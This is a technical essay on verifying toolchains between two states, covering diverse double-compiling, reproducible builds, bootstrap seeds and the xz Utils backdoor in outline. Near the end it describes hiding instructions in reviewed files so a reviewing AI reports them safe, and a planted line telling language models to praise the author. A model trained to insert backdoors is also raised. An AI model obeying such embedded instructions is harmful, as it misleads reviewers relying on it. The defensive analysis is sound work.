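DDC resembles N-version programming, an older method that did worse than its supporters had hoped. Several teams independently write a program to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority's answer is used. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested such versions on a million inputs. When one version failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it than chance would predict. Part of the reason may be that different programmers have trouble with the same parts of a specification. If independently written programs share mistakes, two compilers might agree because both are wrong. A member of Wheeler's doctoral committee asked him about this, and another member had been involved in the experiment.

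Wheeler replied that Knight and Leveson studied mistakes by programmers who were all trying to do the same thing, while DDC looks for subverted compilers, which have a different purpose from honest ones. Two compilers won't acquire the same self-copying backdoor by accident. Knight and Leveson also needed their versions to agree on every input the programs might meet in years of use, but in DDC the only inputs that matter are sP and sX.

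He accepted that their finding applies in one case. If both compilers make the same mistake in compiling this source, DDC will miss it. He expected this to be rare because developers test mature compilers heavily, often by having them compile themselves.

This is a good answer for accidental faults. But an attacker can make two compilers fail together by putting the same backdoor in both. B can't estimate how likely that is from experiments with honest programmers, so it has to judge from the compilers' history.

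### Compilers written by AI agents

Wheeler suggested in 2009 that a defender could write a compiler just for DDC and keep it secret. AI has made this much cheaper. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 AI agents wrote a C compiler in Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The code it generates runs more slowly than GCC's does with all optimisations turned off, but this doesn't matter for DDC.

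Carlini's compiler handles only C, so B would need something more to check a current version of GCC, which is written in C++. His compiler could be a candidate for checking tcc or an older version of GCC written in C.

The agents had no internet access while they worked, but the model behind them had learned from existing compilers. Lattner, who had built the C compiler Clang, read the code and found its design similar to that of LLVM, the project that includes Clang. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he concluded that the training data included LLVM and GCC and that the model had "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust".

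This common origin matters less than it seems for a trusting-trust attack, because the backdoor exists only in a compiler's binary, and a model that has read GCC's source won't have seen it. But the model could have learned GCC's and LLVM's mistakes, which raises the chance of Wheeler's exception, where two compilers get the same piece of source wrong in the same way.

B should worry more about which binaries helped to make T. A Rust compiler turned the agents' code into a binary, and the standard Rust compiler uses LLVM to generate machine code. Carlini's compiler also had no reliable assembler or linker of its own, so he used GCC's for the demonstration, and the compiler still relies on GCC for a small part of Linux on PCs. Any of these tools could pass on a backdoor. To find bugs in their compiler, the agents also compiled most of the kernel with GCC and the rest with their own compiler,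 then checked whether the kernel worked. This ties the new compiler to GCC much less closely, because none of GCC's machine code has to end up in it.

If A and B each ask the same AI model to write a secret compiler, the model is a common origin, and the two compilers may closely resemble each other. If a company in state A trained the model, B might also fear that the company had trained it to insert a backdoor. The backdoor would be in the source code, where B could look for it, but B would have to read 100,000 lines.

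Researchers have begun to measure whether AI-written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisits Knight and Leveson's question with 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. On average, three programs deciding by majority vote were more reliable than a single program. The programs therefore don't all share the same faults, but many of their failures may still coincide. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers twelve models and 224 problems, points out that earlier studies measured the correctness or variety of the code, neither of which shows whether programs fail independently. B therefore can't conclude that two compilers are independent just because their code looks different.

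A small compiler might also come with a proof that it is correct. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) studies Axon, a compiler for a relatively small language, and cautions that the findings may not hold for larger ones. T also needs an operating system to run on, and agents have started to write those. *TinyMonOS* (2026) presents an operating system that, like the compiler that builds it, was written entirely by AI.

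### Two secret compilers

If A wants to beat DDC by subverting T, it has to do so before it knows which compiler B will use. Suppose B picks at random from ten suitable compilers, and A has put a matching backdoor into three of them. B then catches A with probability 7/10 in a single run. If B runs the test with two different compilers, A escapes only if both are among its three, which has probability 3/10 × 2/9 = 1/15. B therefore catches A with probability 14/15. B won't know how many compilers A has subverted, but it can add a compiler of its own that A has never seen. To escape detection, A would then have to get the backdoor into that compiler through the tools that built it.

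A has the same reason to check, since B's agents could have subverted a compiler that both states download. Each state can therefore choose a T in secret, run the test at home on an offline machine, and report the hash of its stage 2. Neither has to reveal its T, because under the conditions of Wheeler's proof, stage 2 is the same whichever sound compiler the tester starts with. If B gets a match, B has that evidence whatever A reports.

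If B reports a mismatch and A reports a match, B can hand over its stage 2 without revealing T, and engineers from both sides can examine where that stage 2 differs from X. In the Lisp trial, this comparison led directly to the backdoor. B might be lying to discredit A, or its T might be faulty. To check, the two states could repeat the test together with several more compilers, some chosen by each side. A real backdoor in X will cause a mismatch with every T that is sound and free of that backdoor, while tests with the other compilers will not support a false accusation.

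B could also skip the comparison and use its own stage 2, which is a clean compiler if T is sound and the source is clean. Wheeler objects that B would then depend on T alone, whereas with DDC an attacker has to subvert both T and X. A would also have little reason to accept a binary that B had made with a secret compiler, but both can accept X once each has reproduced it separately.

In a mailing-list message, *diverse double-compilation*, Štikonas (2023) argues that DDC is unnecessary for anyone who builds T up from a tiny starting binary, because whatever T compiles is then already trusted. That works for a user who has checked the starting binary and all the source code in the steps that follow. A and B would each have to do this for themselves, and if one of them made a mistake, comparing the results could still reveal it.

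## Rebuilding the toolchain from source

Diverse double-compiling only works if the tester can repeat the original build exactly, and Wheeler could not do this with Fedora's GCC binary. A and B would face the same difficulty with every binary in their facility. Developers of Linux and other free software have worked on this problem for more than ten years under the name "reproducible builds". A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the result bit for bit (Levsen, *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, 2026).

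### Why honest builds differ

Two people who compile the same source with the same compiler often get different files, because the output includes details of the machine and the time of the build. Levsen's slide of common causes lists "timestamps" several times before any other cause. *Kettle* (2026) adds file paths, inconsistent ordering and parallel jobs, and *They don't care about this* (2026) mentions the file ownership recorded in archives.

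| What differs | How it gets into the output | The usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | The source asks the compiler for today's date, or an archive stores the time of each file | Give the build tools a fixed date to use instead of the clock |
| File paths | The compiler or linker records the folder in which it worked | Build in a folder with an agreed name, or have the compiler substitute a fixed path |
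| Order | The file system lists files in no particular order, and parallel jobs finish in a different order each time | Sort every list before using it |
| User names | An archive stores the owner of each file | Set the owner to the same value everywhere |

The fixed date comes from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which usually holds the time of the last change to the source. Nixpkgs, the package collection behind the NixOS operating system, applies this setting to its packages and automatically checks that the build folder's name does not appear in the result. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt hundreds of thousands of Nix packages for *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* and found that build dates still caused about 15% of the mismatches.

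Developers have two main tools for tracking down the rest. Diffoscope unpacks two files layer by layer and shows where they differ. Disorderfs is a file system that deliberately introduces irregularities, such as listing files in an odd order, so that a build that depends on the order fails in testing.

None of these differences is harmful by itself. But as long as B expects the hashes to differ, it can't tell whether a mismatch comes from a timestamp or a backdoor without examining every difference. Levsen's slide ends with a warning that there may be backdoors among the rest.

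### What a match proves

If B rebuilds a binary from the agreed source and gets the same hash as A, B knows that A's build machines added nothing that B's did not. Malka and colleagues describe how a user can wait until several independent parties report the same result, so that an attacker has to compromise all of them. Levsen runs reproduce.debian.net, a public service that rebuilds Debian Linux packages, and he asks others to run their own because he thinks nobody should have to trust him. Debian has five or six such rebuilders. A and B could manage with two, since each trusts only itself, though a third state's rebuild would help if their results differed.

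Like diverse double-compiling, rebuilding can't detect a backdoor in the source itself, which is why the xz attack needs separate treatment.

It also leaves out the tools that the rebuilders share. Debian's service recreates the original build environment from a file that lists the exact version of every package in it, and installs those packages, including the compiler, as Debian's prebuilt binaries. Malka and colleagues likewise took each package's dependencies from the official Nix archive of prebuilt software. Such an experiment tests each package separately and assumes that its dependencies are sound, so it would miss a backdoor in the archive's own compiler. Malka and colleagues left open how much of NixOS anyone could rebuild without the archive, a question that researchers had recently explored for Guix.

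### How much anyone can rebuild

On 9 May 2026, Levsen gave a rate of 97.2% for Debian's next release on ordinary PC processors, with 512 source packages still failing. The rate was 95.6% for the current stable release, but only 82.7% for its security updates. Just 15 source packages caused that shortfall, so the figure could change quickly, but security updates are what A and B would most need to check in a hurry.

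These figures come from repeating Debian's own build as closely as possible. An older Debian test varies the build conditions to find out which ones affect the result. A and B need the first kind of test to approve a particular binary, but they could use the second beforehand to find packages likely to cause arguments.

Debian's release team now also keeps new packages out of the next release if they don't rebuild identically, and blocks updates to packages that used to rebuild identically and no longer do. Maintainers can ask for exceptions (Debian, 2026). Levsen calls full reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical". A and B have an easier task than Debian because they need a few hundred packages rather than tens of thousands, and can leave out those that fail.

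Malka and colleagues rebuilt 709,816 Nix packages from 17 snapshots taken between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% of the packages could still be built. Between 69% and 91% of each snapshot came out identical, and the share generally rose in later snapshots. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid catalogue had once confirmed as reproducible (study summarised in the July report of Reproducible Builds, 2026). Only 83% could still be built, and 94% of those were identical. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. The Nix experiment avoided that problem because the archive had kept the source code and the build tools. A treaty may last for decades, so A and B should each store a copy of everything that goes into a build, including the tools.

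### From 357 bytes to GCC

A reproducible compiler still needs a compiler to build it. A file called *BOOTSTRAP* in Debian's source archive compares this to a yogurt recipe that begins by adding yogurt to milk. Developers can avoid this circularity by starting with a bootstrap seed, a program so small that a person can check its machine code, and building every later tool from source.

GNU Guix, the operating system whose developers took part in the test of Mes, has reduced its seed to hex0, a 357-byte program. The source of hex0 is a text file that gives each byte as two hexadecimal digits, with explanatory comments. hex0 removes the comments from such a file and turns the digits into bytes, so it can build itself from its own source. The Guix developers therefore count the seed as source code. A patient reader can check all 714 digits using the processor's manual.

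janneke (2022), in *The Full Source Bootstrap*, lists the small tools that come next, and GNU describes the later part of the chain. The main steps are these:

| Tool | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Writing machine code as digits, with comments |
| hex1 and hex2 | Giving names to places in the program, so that nobody has to count bytes to work out where a jump should go |
| M0 | Writing instructions by name instead of by number |
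| cc_x86 | Compiling a small part of the C language |
| M2-Planet | Compiling a larger part of C, enough to build GNU Mes |
| GNU Mes | Running programs in the Scheme language, including a C compiler called MesCC |
| TinyCC (tcc) | Compiling most C programs |
| GCC 2.95.3, with old versions of the C library, assembler and linker | Building later versions of GCC, and so the rest of the system |

At the time of the announcement, more than 22,000 packages could be traced back to this one seed, according to Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*. Other systems have since adopted the method, including NixOS, according to Zakaria (2026) in *A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel*. Zakaria also ports the chain to Bazel, a build tool from Google whose users normally download ready-made compilers.

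The 357 bytes do not include all the precompiled code that the build relies on. The seed runs on an already compiled operating system kernel, and Guix uses a prebuilt copy of Guile, a Scheme interpreter, to direct the first builds. A backdoor in either could alter the result. Reviewers also have to read the much larger source code of every tool in the chain, including a version of GCC from 2001, because a backdoor in any one of them could carry over into the next.

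Still, the early steps rarely change, so A and B would have to review them only once. Each could check the seed, run the chain on its own machines and report the hash of the resulting GCC. If the hashes match, neither side has relied on a compiler binary from the other.

### Starting from a shell

*A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, a master's thesis from Montreal, proposes starting instead from a shell, the program that carries out typed commands and scripts on Unix-like systems. POSIX is the standard that lets the same script run in different shells. Laurent Huberdeau told Guix developers about the thesis on 6 January 2026, according to Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), and announced it more widely a month later.

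Huberdeau's compiler, pnut, began as a program written in C that translates C into shell scripts. As *The Design of a Self-Compiling C Transpiler Targeting POSIX Shell* (2024) explains, pnut can translate its own source, which gives a C compiler in the form of a script that people can read. The rest follows in three steps:

1. Any POSIX shell runs the script, which compiles pnut's C source into an ordinary binary.
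2. That binary compiles TinyCC.
3. TinyCC starts the climb to GCC, much as it does in Guix.

In February 2026, Huberdeau wrote that pnut could now build TinyCC, but he was still packaging this step so others could repeat it.

One objection, raised in a NixOS forum thread on the 2024 paper, is that a shell is itself a compiled program. It is also far too large to check by hand. Pnut addresses this with diverse double-compiling instead of a seed that people can audit, according to *Pnut*, the project's NLnet grant page. A tester can run the script in bash, ksh, dash and zsh, which are separate programs, and compare the binaries. B could also use a shell binary older than pnut, as Wheeler advised for compilers.

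The two approaches complement each other because one relies on a seed that people can read and the other on comparing several unrelated programs. Both pass through TinyCC. If B built the same version of TinyCC both ways and then compiled its source again with each copy, the results should be identical, and a mismatch would show that something was wrong in one of the chains.

### Go's chain of releases

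Go, a programming language from Google, can still be built from source starting with a C compiler because its developers kept their old compilers. Go's compiler was originally a C program. After the developers rewrote it in Go, building Go required "another Go that already works", as *Go under the hood* puts it. Each release therefore names an earlier one that can compile it. A C compiler builds Go 1.4, the last release with a compiler in C. Go 1.4 can build 1.17, which builds 1.20, and the chain continues in steps of about a year to the current version.

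This chain is much shorter than the one from hex0, and every step is in a language that many programmers read easily. But it needs a C compiler to start from. A and B could use the GCC they had built from the seed.

Go toolchain builds are also reproducible. Cox (2023), in *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains*, argues that the least visible way to attack an open-source project is to replace a binary without changing its source. Since Go 1.21, anyone can rebuild the binaries on Go's download page, on any kind of machine, and the Go project publishes the results of a daily rebuild. The old compiler that starts the build leaves no trace in the final files, because the new compiler recompiles itself before they are produced.

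*verifying go reproducible builds* describes two problems that an outsider had when checking the published files. Google had accidentally built one release for ARM processors with the wrong setting, so the checker's rebuild didn't match until he used the same setting. The versions for Apple computers also carry a digital signature that only Google can create, so he had to remove it before comparing. He did this with code written by Google, and at first he didn't know whether that code might also remove a backdoor. He later learned enough about Apple's file format to be satisfied that it didn't. A and B would have to examine any such exception in the same way, because anything the comparison ignores could hide a backdoor.

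### Compilers with a proof

Matching hashes show that two builds agree, but an honest compiler can still translate a program wrongly. A verified compiler comes with a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that it does not. The best known is CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria. Its central theorem says roughly that, for any source program s whose behaviour the C language fully defines,

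if compile(s) = a, then behaviours(a) ⊆ behaviours(s).

In words, the assembly code a does only what the source s allows. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with millions of random programs and found mistranslations in every one. In CompCert, they found mistranslations only in parts that the proof did not cover.

The theorem has limits that an attacker could use. It does not cover programs with undefined behaviour, such as those that write past the end of an array, and many security flaws are of this kind. It depends on formal descriptions of C and of the processor, which may contain errors. It also covers compilation only as far as assembly code, so an ordinary assembler and linker still make the final binary. CompCert itself must also be compiled. Leroy wrote most of it in the language of the proof assistant Coq, which converts it into OCaml, and an ordinary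 OCaml compiler then produces the binary. If that OCaml compiler contained a backdoor like Thompson's, CompCert's binary could be malicious even though the proof was correct.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, largely closes this last gap. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside a theorem prover, so that each step was a logical deduction. This produced a theorem that the resulting machine code correctly implements the compiler they had proved correct. A user still has to trust the theorem prover, the descriptions of the language and the processor, the chip, and a small amount of code that handles input and output.

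Neither CompCert nor CakeML could build the facility's framework, PyTorch, because it consists largely of C++ and GPU code, which they can't compile. They would be more useful to A and B lower in the software stack, for example to compile a small program that hashes files.

### PyTorch and JAX

AI developers install most of their software from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where rebuilding works much less well than in Debian. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tried to rebuild 10,449 popular releases with two automatic tools. The first tool rebuilt 68.0% of them and the second 56.5%, but only 15.4% of the first tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the second's were identical to the published files. The first tool failed most often because it could not find the package's source code. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, explains that Python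 packages have no standard record of the source they came from, and that only one of the two package formats has a place to list the build tools.

Dietrich and colleagues also built a tool that uses fixed rules to ignore harmless differences. It accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds made from the right source. That is a sensible compromise for ordinary users, but A and B would have to agree on every rule. The study also left out 1,731 releases that contain compiled code, which neither tool can rebuild, and compiled code performs nearly all the computation in an AI framework.

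PyTorch shows how much effort rebuilding one framework can take. Ludovic Courtès, who founded Guix, found that it bundled the source code of 41 other projects, according to LWN's notice *Courtès: What's in a package* (2021). In September 2021, he compared PyTorch binaries from two of Guix's build farms and found that the main CPU library differed because of NNPACK, one of the bundled projects. After separating it out, he confirmed that PyTorch itself was reproducible, but NNPACK still was not. In March 2025, a test by Reproducible Builds found Debian's package of PyTorch 2.6.0 reproducible.

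PyTorch can be rebuilt from source, as long as it runs without a GPU. Debian's standard package runs on the CPU, and Guix says its *python-pytorch 2.0.1* also lacks GPU support. No comparable public result seems to exist for the GPU version that a large model needs.

One obstacle is that NVCC, NVIDIA's compiler for GPU programs, can produce different output from the same source. In *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user compiled the same four-line file twice with CUDA 12.6 and got two different hashes. NVCC had generated an internal name for a variable, and part of that name changed on every run, even though the user had turned on an option to keep random file paths out of the result. Rewriting the source to avoid anonymous namespaces made the output stable, but doing that throughout a large framework would be tedious. Debian's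 developers have seen a similar problem in the video software ffmpeg. Reproducible Builds' *Notes for ffmpeg* records that GPU-related files vary for reasons nobody has yet determined.

JAX is a better starting point. JAX's *Building from source* describes a build that ignores the Python installed on the machine, uses a fixed copy of the XLA compiler, and pins every Python dependency to an exact version and hash. The build can also compile GPU code with Clang, which is open source, instead of NVCC. These measures give A and B the same inputs, but they do not guarantee identical output, and the documentation does not state that they do.

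Some of those inputs are themselves binaries. By default, Bazel downloads NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit, its cuDNN library for neural networks and its NCCL library for moving data between GPUs. PyTorch likewise requires exact versions of NVIDIA packages on Linux, including cuBLAS for matrix multiplication. NVIDIA publishes the source of NCCL, so B could rebuild it, but NVIDIA distributes cuBLAS and cuDNN only as binaries. Even Clang relies on a closed-source NVIDIA program to turn its output into the GPU's final machine code.

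*Numbat* (2026) notes that a GPU installation of a typical framework is hard to reproduce and audit because it spans hundreds of packages whose versions depend on one another and on the driver. It presents a self-contained framework, written in Zig, that can compile GPU code with its own compiler. B could rebuild such a framework more easily and avoid some of the closed libraries, but it would still need NVIDIA's driver to run the compiled code on NVIDIA's chips.

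With unmodified PyTorch or JAX, B can rebuild the operating system, the C compiler and most of the framework, and can check that its copies of the closed libraries have the same hashes as A's. But most of a language model's computing time goes to matrix multiplication. If the framework uses cuBLAS for this, the model's answers depend on code that B cannot rebuild unless the company in state A provides the source.

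## The xz Utils backdoor and hostile source releases

Even if A and B built their compiler from a seed that both had checked, and every rebuild produced identical binaries, they would still depend on the people who write the source code. In the attack on xz Utils, a set of free compression tools, the attacker became one of those people.

The project is small, but nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to an analysis cited in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Its only maintainer was Lasse Collin, who had designed its file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008. He accepted changes and published new versions in his free time, unpaid.

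### Two years of useful patches

Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins on 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a harmless patch. The next one, a month later, fixed what seemed to be a problem with reproducible builds. Jia Tan eventually wrote more than 500 patches for several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). One early patch to another library, libarchive, looks suspicious in hindsight because it replaced a function with a less secure one in November 2021 (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, 2024). Libarchive accepted the change, and it is still unclear whether it had anything to do with xz.

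In April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's work. Another account, Dennis Ens, joined in the next month. Collin replied in June that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand part of the project to someone else. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the email addresses involved had appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks the accounts were probably fakes created to pressure Collin.

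Jia Tan could change the code without anyone's approval by the end of 2022 and first published a release in March 2023. The preparations that followed looked like ordinary maintenance. In June, an account named Hans Jansen contributed a feature that lets the library choose the fastest version of a function as a program loads. The backdoor later depended on this feature. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) says the feature could have been a genuine improvement, but the account contributed nothing after the attack came to light. In July, Jia Tan asked Google to turn the feature off in OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests important open-source programs with unusual inputs. According to Lins and colleagues, a bot marked the request as ready because it came from a maintainer, and Google quickly accepted it.

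### Five weeks in 2024

Jia Tan added the hidden payload on 23 February 2024 and released version 5.6.0 the next day. On 29 February, a developer proposed a change to another program, systemd, that would have cut the link between xz and the attack's target. On 4 March, testers at Red Hat saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Jia Tan published a fake fix for these errors on 8 March. The real fix, on 9 March, replaced the two files that held the payload with new versions. Jia Tan said that the old files contained random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

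Jia Tan also lobbied Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new versions, and Hans Jansen reappeared to ask Debian to do the same. Debian adopted version 5.6.1 on 27 March.

The next day, Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, privately warned Debian and other distributors. He had noticed that logins over SSH, the standard program for controlling a computer remotely, were using too much processor time on his Debian test machines. A rejected login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen Valgrind errors. On 29 March he published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), explaining that he had first suspected Debian's own package but then found that the problem came from the xz project itself. By then the backdoor had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but few ordinary users.

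### How the backdoor got into the binary

Projects like xz publish their source in two forms, a repository and release archives. The repository is a public record of the code and every change to it. Each release archive is a single file containing the source for one version. It usually also includes generated build scripts, so that users don't need the tools that generate them. Many Linux distributions built xz from the release archives.

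Jia Tan divided the attack between the project's repository and its release archive. The payload was in the repository, inside two binary files that looked like test data. Developers need damaged files to test a decompression program, and according to a long-standing note in the project, they had made many of these by hand and no source code for them existed. The build script that extracted the payload was only in the archive. Funk (2024), writing in the same thread as Freund, found that it was an altered copy of a standard script from Gnulib, a GNU collection of shared code.

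Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) follows the extraction line by line. In outline, it worked like this:

1. When someone built xz from the archive, the altered script searched the test files for a marker and found one that was supposedly corrupt.
2. It repaired this file by swapping a few byte values. The result was a short script, which extracted a longer one from the other test file.
3. The longer script checked where it was running. It stopped unless the build was for Linux on ordinary 64-bit PC processors, used GCC and the GNU linker, and was producing a Debian or RPM package.
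4. If everything was as expected, it decrypted a piece of ready-made machine code and had the linker add it to liblzma, the library that other programs use to read xz files.

Freund suspected that the packaging check was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 could also look for further scripts in test files that did not yet exist. This would have let the attacker update the backdoor by adding a new test file, which would attract less attention than rewriting an old one.

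The SSH server does not need liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify the server to report to systemd, which starts programs on most Linux systems, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. The feature from Hans Jansen let the backdoor run while the server was still starting, before the operating system locked the table that tells a program where to find its functions. The backdoor changed one entry in this table so that the server ran the attacker's code first whenever it checked the signature on a user's key. If the key contained a command signed with the attacker's private key, the server carried it out with full administrator rights. Otherwise the login went ahead as usual.

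Nobody without that private key could trigger the backdoor, so testers would not have seen it work however many logins they tried. It also checked for signs of debugging, and Securelist's *XZ backdoor story* describes a setting that turned it off completely. The backdoor was discovered because it searched slowly through lists of function names each time the server started. With a faster search, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

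Even if A and B's facility doesn't run an SSH server, the AI framework loads many libraries into the same process, and any of them could in principle replace one of the framework's functions in the same way. For example, a backdoor in a decompression library could change the model's answers.

### Why a match would have proved nothing

The compilers in this case had not been tampered with. Diverse double-compiling would have correctly shown that GCC matched its source. GCC compiled what the build scripts passed to it, and the linker added precompiled machine code.

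A reproducible build would not have exposed the backdoor either. The scripts extracted the same bytes every time, so everyone who built the Debian package from the same archive with the same tools should have got the same backdoored library. A and B would have compared hashes, found that they matched, and installed the library.

Building everything from a tiny seed also leaves this gap. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, explains that NixOS has to build xz very early because other basic tools' source code comes in xz archives. Its developers usually prefer to build from the repository, but building xz that way requires Autoconf, which itself needs xz. They therefore used the release archive, and NixOS distributed the malicious version. The backdoor stayed out of the binaries only because NixOS does not make Debian or RPM packages.

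### Comparing the archive with the repository

In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, the Debian developer Kekäläinen doubts that a simple comparison of the release archive with the repository would have exposed the altered script, even though the script was missing from the repository. He examined the differences for a later, clean version of xz. The archive contained one generated script of 26,434 lines that was not in the repository, another of 11,524 lines, and dozens of smaller files, so an extra build script would not have stood out. The only visible clue he found was the altered script's version number, 30, when other copies of the same script had numbers like 3 or 5. He concludes that a careful packager could not reasonably have caught the altered script.

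Malka's proposal avoids this problem by comparing the binaries. He builds xz once from the archive and once from the repository, and ignores source differences that don't affect the result. This relies on xz being reproducible, which it was in all 17 snapshots of Nix packages he tested. When he tried the method on version 5.6.1, the two libraries were identical because the backdoor had not activated on NixOS. He then set the variable that the malicious script checked for and built xz both ways again. The library from the archive was now 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210, and a list of their functions revealed the backdoor's entry point.

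So the method would have worked on Debian or Fedora, where it mattered. A and B can easily meet the condition by making the comparison in the exact build environment that produces the facility's binaries. A backdoor that doesn't activate in that environment won't be in those binaries.

A more serious objection is that the attacker would have adapted. In the Debian discussion *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from the repository, Jia Tan would have put the script there too. Another participant replied that someone might have noticed it, because more developers build and test the repository's version. That is possible, but the payload was in the repository for five weeks and nobody objected to it, and Jia Tan could have added the script without anyone's approval.

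One act of sabotage was in the repository itself, so comparing the release archive with the repository would not have revealed it. In late February 2024, a change to xz's build files introduced a typo into a test for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. The typo made the test always fail, so the build treated Landlock as unavailable.

A and B could stop the main attack in either place by deleting all test data before building and running the tests afterwards on a separate copy. The malicious script would then have had nothing to extract. More generally, they could allow a file into a build only if reviewers can read it or regenerate it from something they can read. This rule would be tedious to apply to a whole Linux distribution, but the facility needs far fewer packages. The rule would not have caught the Landlock typo, which was in plain text.

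### An attacker without a name

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name stood for one person or several. The Intercept (2024) got no reply from either Jia Tan or Collin. Collin confirms on his page about the incident, *xz backdoor*, that Jia Tan created and signed the malicious archives. The patience and skill of the attack have led many people to suspect a government, but these are only circumstantial evidence.

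The other clues are weak. Some people studied the time zones recorded with Jia Tan's changes, most of which were eight hours ahead of Greenwich, as in China. Alejandro Colomar, a Linux developer, thought he had found a few telling exceptions, but soon withdrew the claim on the same mailing list, calling it "a red herring" (Colomar, 2024). In any case, the time zone comes from the settings on the author's own computer, which the author can change.

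The xz backdoor is a reason to doubt deterrence. Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary is afraid of getting caught, but whoever was behind Jia Tan was caught and seems to have lost little more than a false identity and about two and a half years of work. A would have to answer for a backdoor that B found in a driver from A's chip company, but it could blame an unknown contributor for one in an open-source library. A would therefore do better to attack through a library that neither state controls, and B should review such libraries at least as strictly as A's own software.

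Infected files also remained available after the attack. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company found 12 Debian images containing the backdoor on Docker Hub, a public site for ready-made software environments. Including images built on top of these, it found more than 35. Binarly had checked only a small part of the site and only images based on Debian. It asked Debian's maintainers to remove the 12 images, but they left them in place because they thought users should choose current ones. The practical danger is small, since an attacker would need the private key and network access to a running SSH server. But A and B will also keep old software so that they can repeat old builds, and they will need a way to mark a stored version as unsafe without deleting it.

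### Faster routes into AI packages

Attacks on AI software have usually been quicker and cruder than the xz backdoor. Attackers compromised LiteLLM in early 2026 through one of its dependencies, without spending years earning anyone's trust. At the end of 2022, PyTorch's developers reported that someone had uploaded a package to PyPI called torchtriton, the same name as a component that PyTorch's test versions normally got from the project's own server. The installer gave priority to the PyPI copy, which collected users' files and sent them to the attacker.

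The methods from the previous section work well against both. A build that accepts only dependencies with an agreed hash, as JAX's does for its Python packages, would have rejected the false torchtriton. If malicious code enters only in a project's build pipeline, as seems to have happened with LiteLLM, B can avoid it by building the reviewed source on its own machines. Neither measure would have stopped the xz backdoor, because the project's own maintainer published the malicious code in an official release.

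A state that expects a treaty to last for decades has reason to wait two years, even though thieves who want passwords have little. The haste of most known attacks on AI packages should therefore not reassure B.

### Review by people and by AI

Lins and colleagues discuss several ways to make a takeover like Jia Tan's harder. A project could require a second person to approve each change, pay its maintainers so they have time for reviews, and check the identity of anyone who becomes a maintainer. Debian's package maintainers already meet in person and inspect each other's identity documents. These measures would help against a lone criminal with a false name but would do less against a government, which can supply real people with real passports. Lins and colleagues also note that an attacker could bribe or blackmail an honest maintainer.

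Requiring several people to approve each release is more promising. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) argues that if xz had needed two out of three signatures, the attacker would have had to steal another key or get the release past another reviewer. But the extra signature is useful only if the reviewer examines what is in the archive, a task that *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* calls "hard and boring work for humans".

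AI models can do the tedious work of reviewing code changes. Kekäläinen suggests giving a language model every difference between two versions and asking which might have introduced a backdoor. A current model could plausibly have caught the xz script, because few legitimate build scripts search test data for a marker and run what they find. The model could also have compared the file with the Gnulib original, as Funk did by hand on the day Freund published his report.

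However, a capable attacker will prepare for AI review. It can run each draft of a backdoor through the same models and revise it until none of them flags it. It can also hide instructions to the reviewing model in the files under review. Kekäläinen's post has a line near the end, apparently meant for language models, instructing them to praise him whenever they mention him. That line is harmless, but a comment in a source file could instruct a model to report that the file is safe. A and B should each use a reviewing model that the other cannot test backdoors against, and treat its approval as weaker evidence than the problems it flags, which people can check.

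### What a proof of memory safety covers

Hostile code is much harder to get past a machine-checked proof than past a reviewer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

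A proof of memory safety shows that, within the limits of the proof, a program cannot make errors such as writing past the end of an array. One of Anthropic's examples covers single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, and only for inputs up to a certain size.

A proof like this for liblzma would not have stopped the xz attack. It would have covered the library's C source code, but the malicious machine code was not part of that source. The build added that code to the binary, and the proof would have remained valid.

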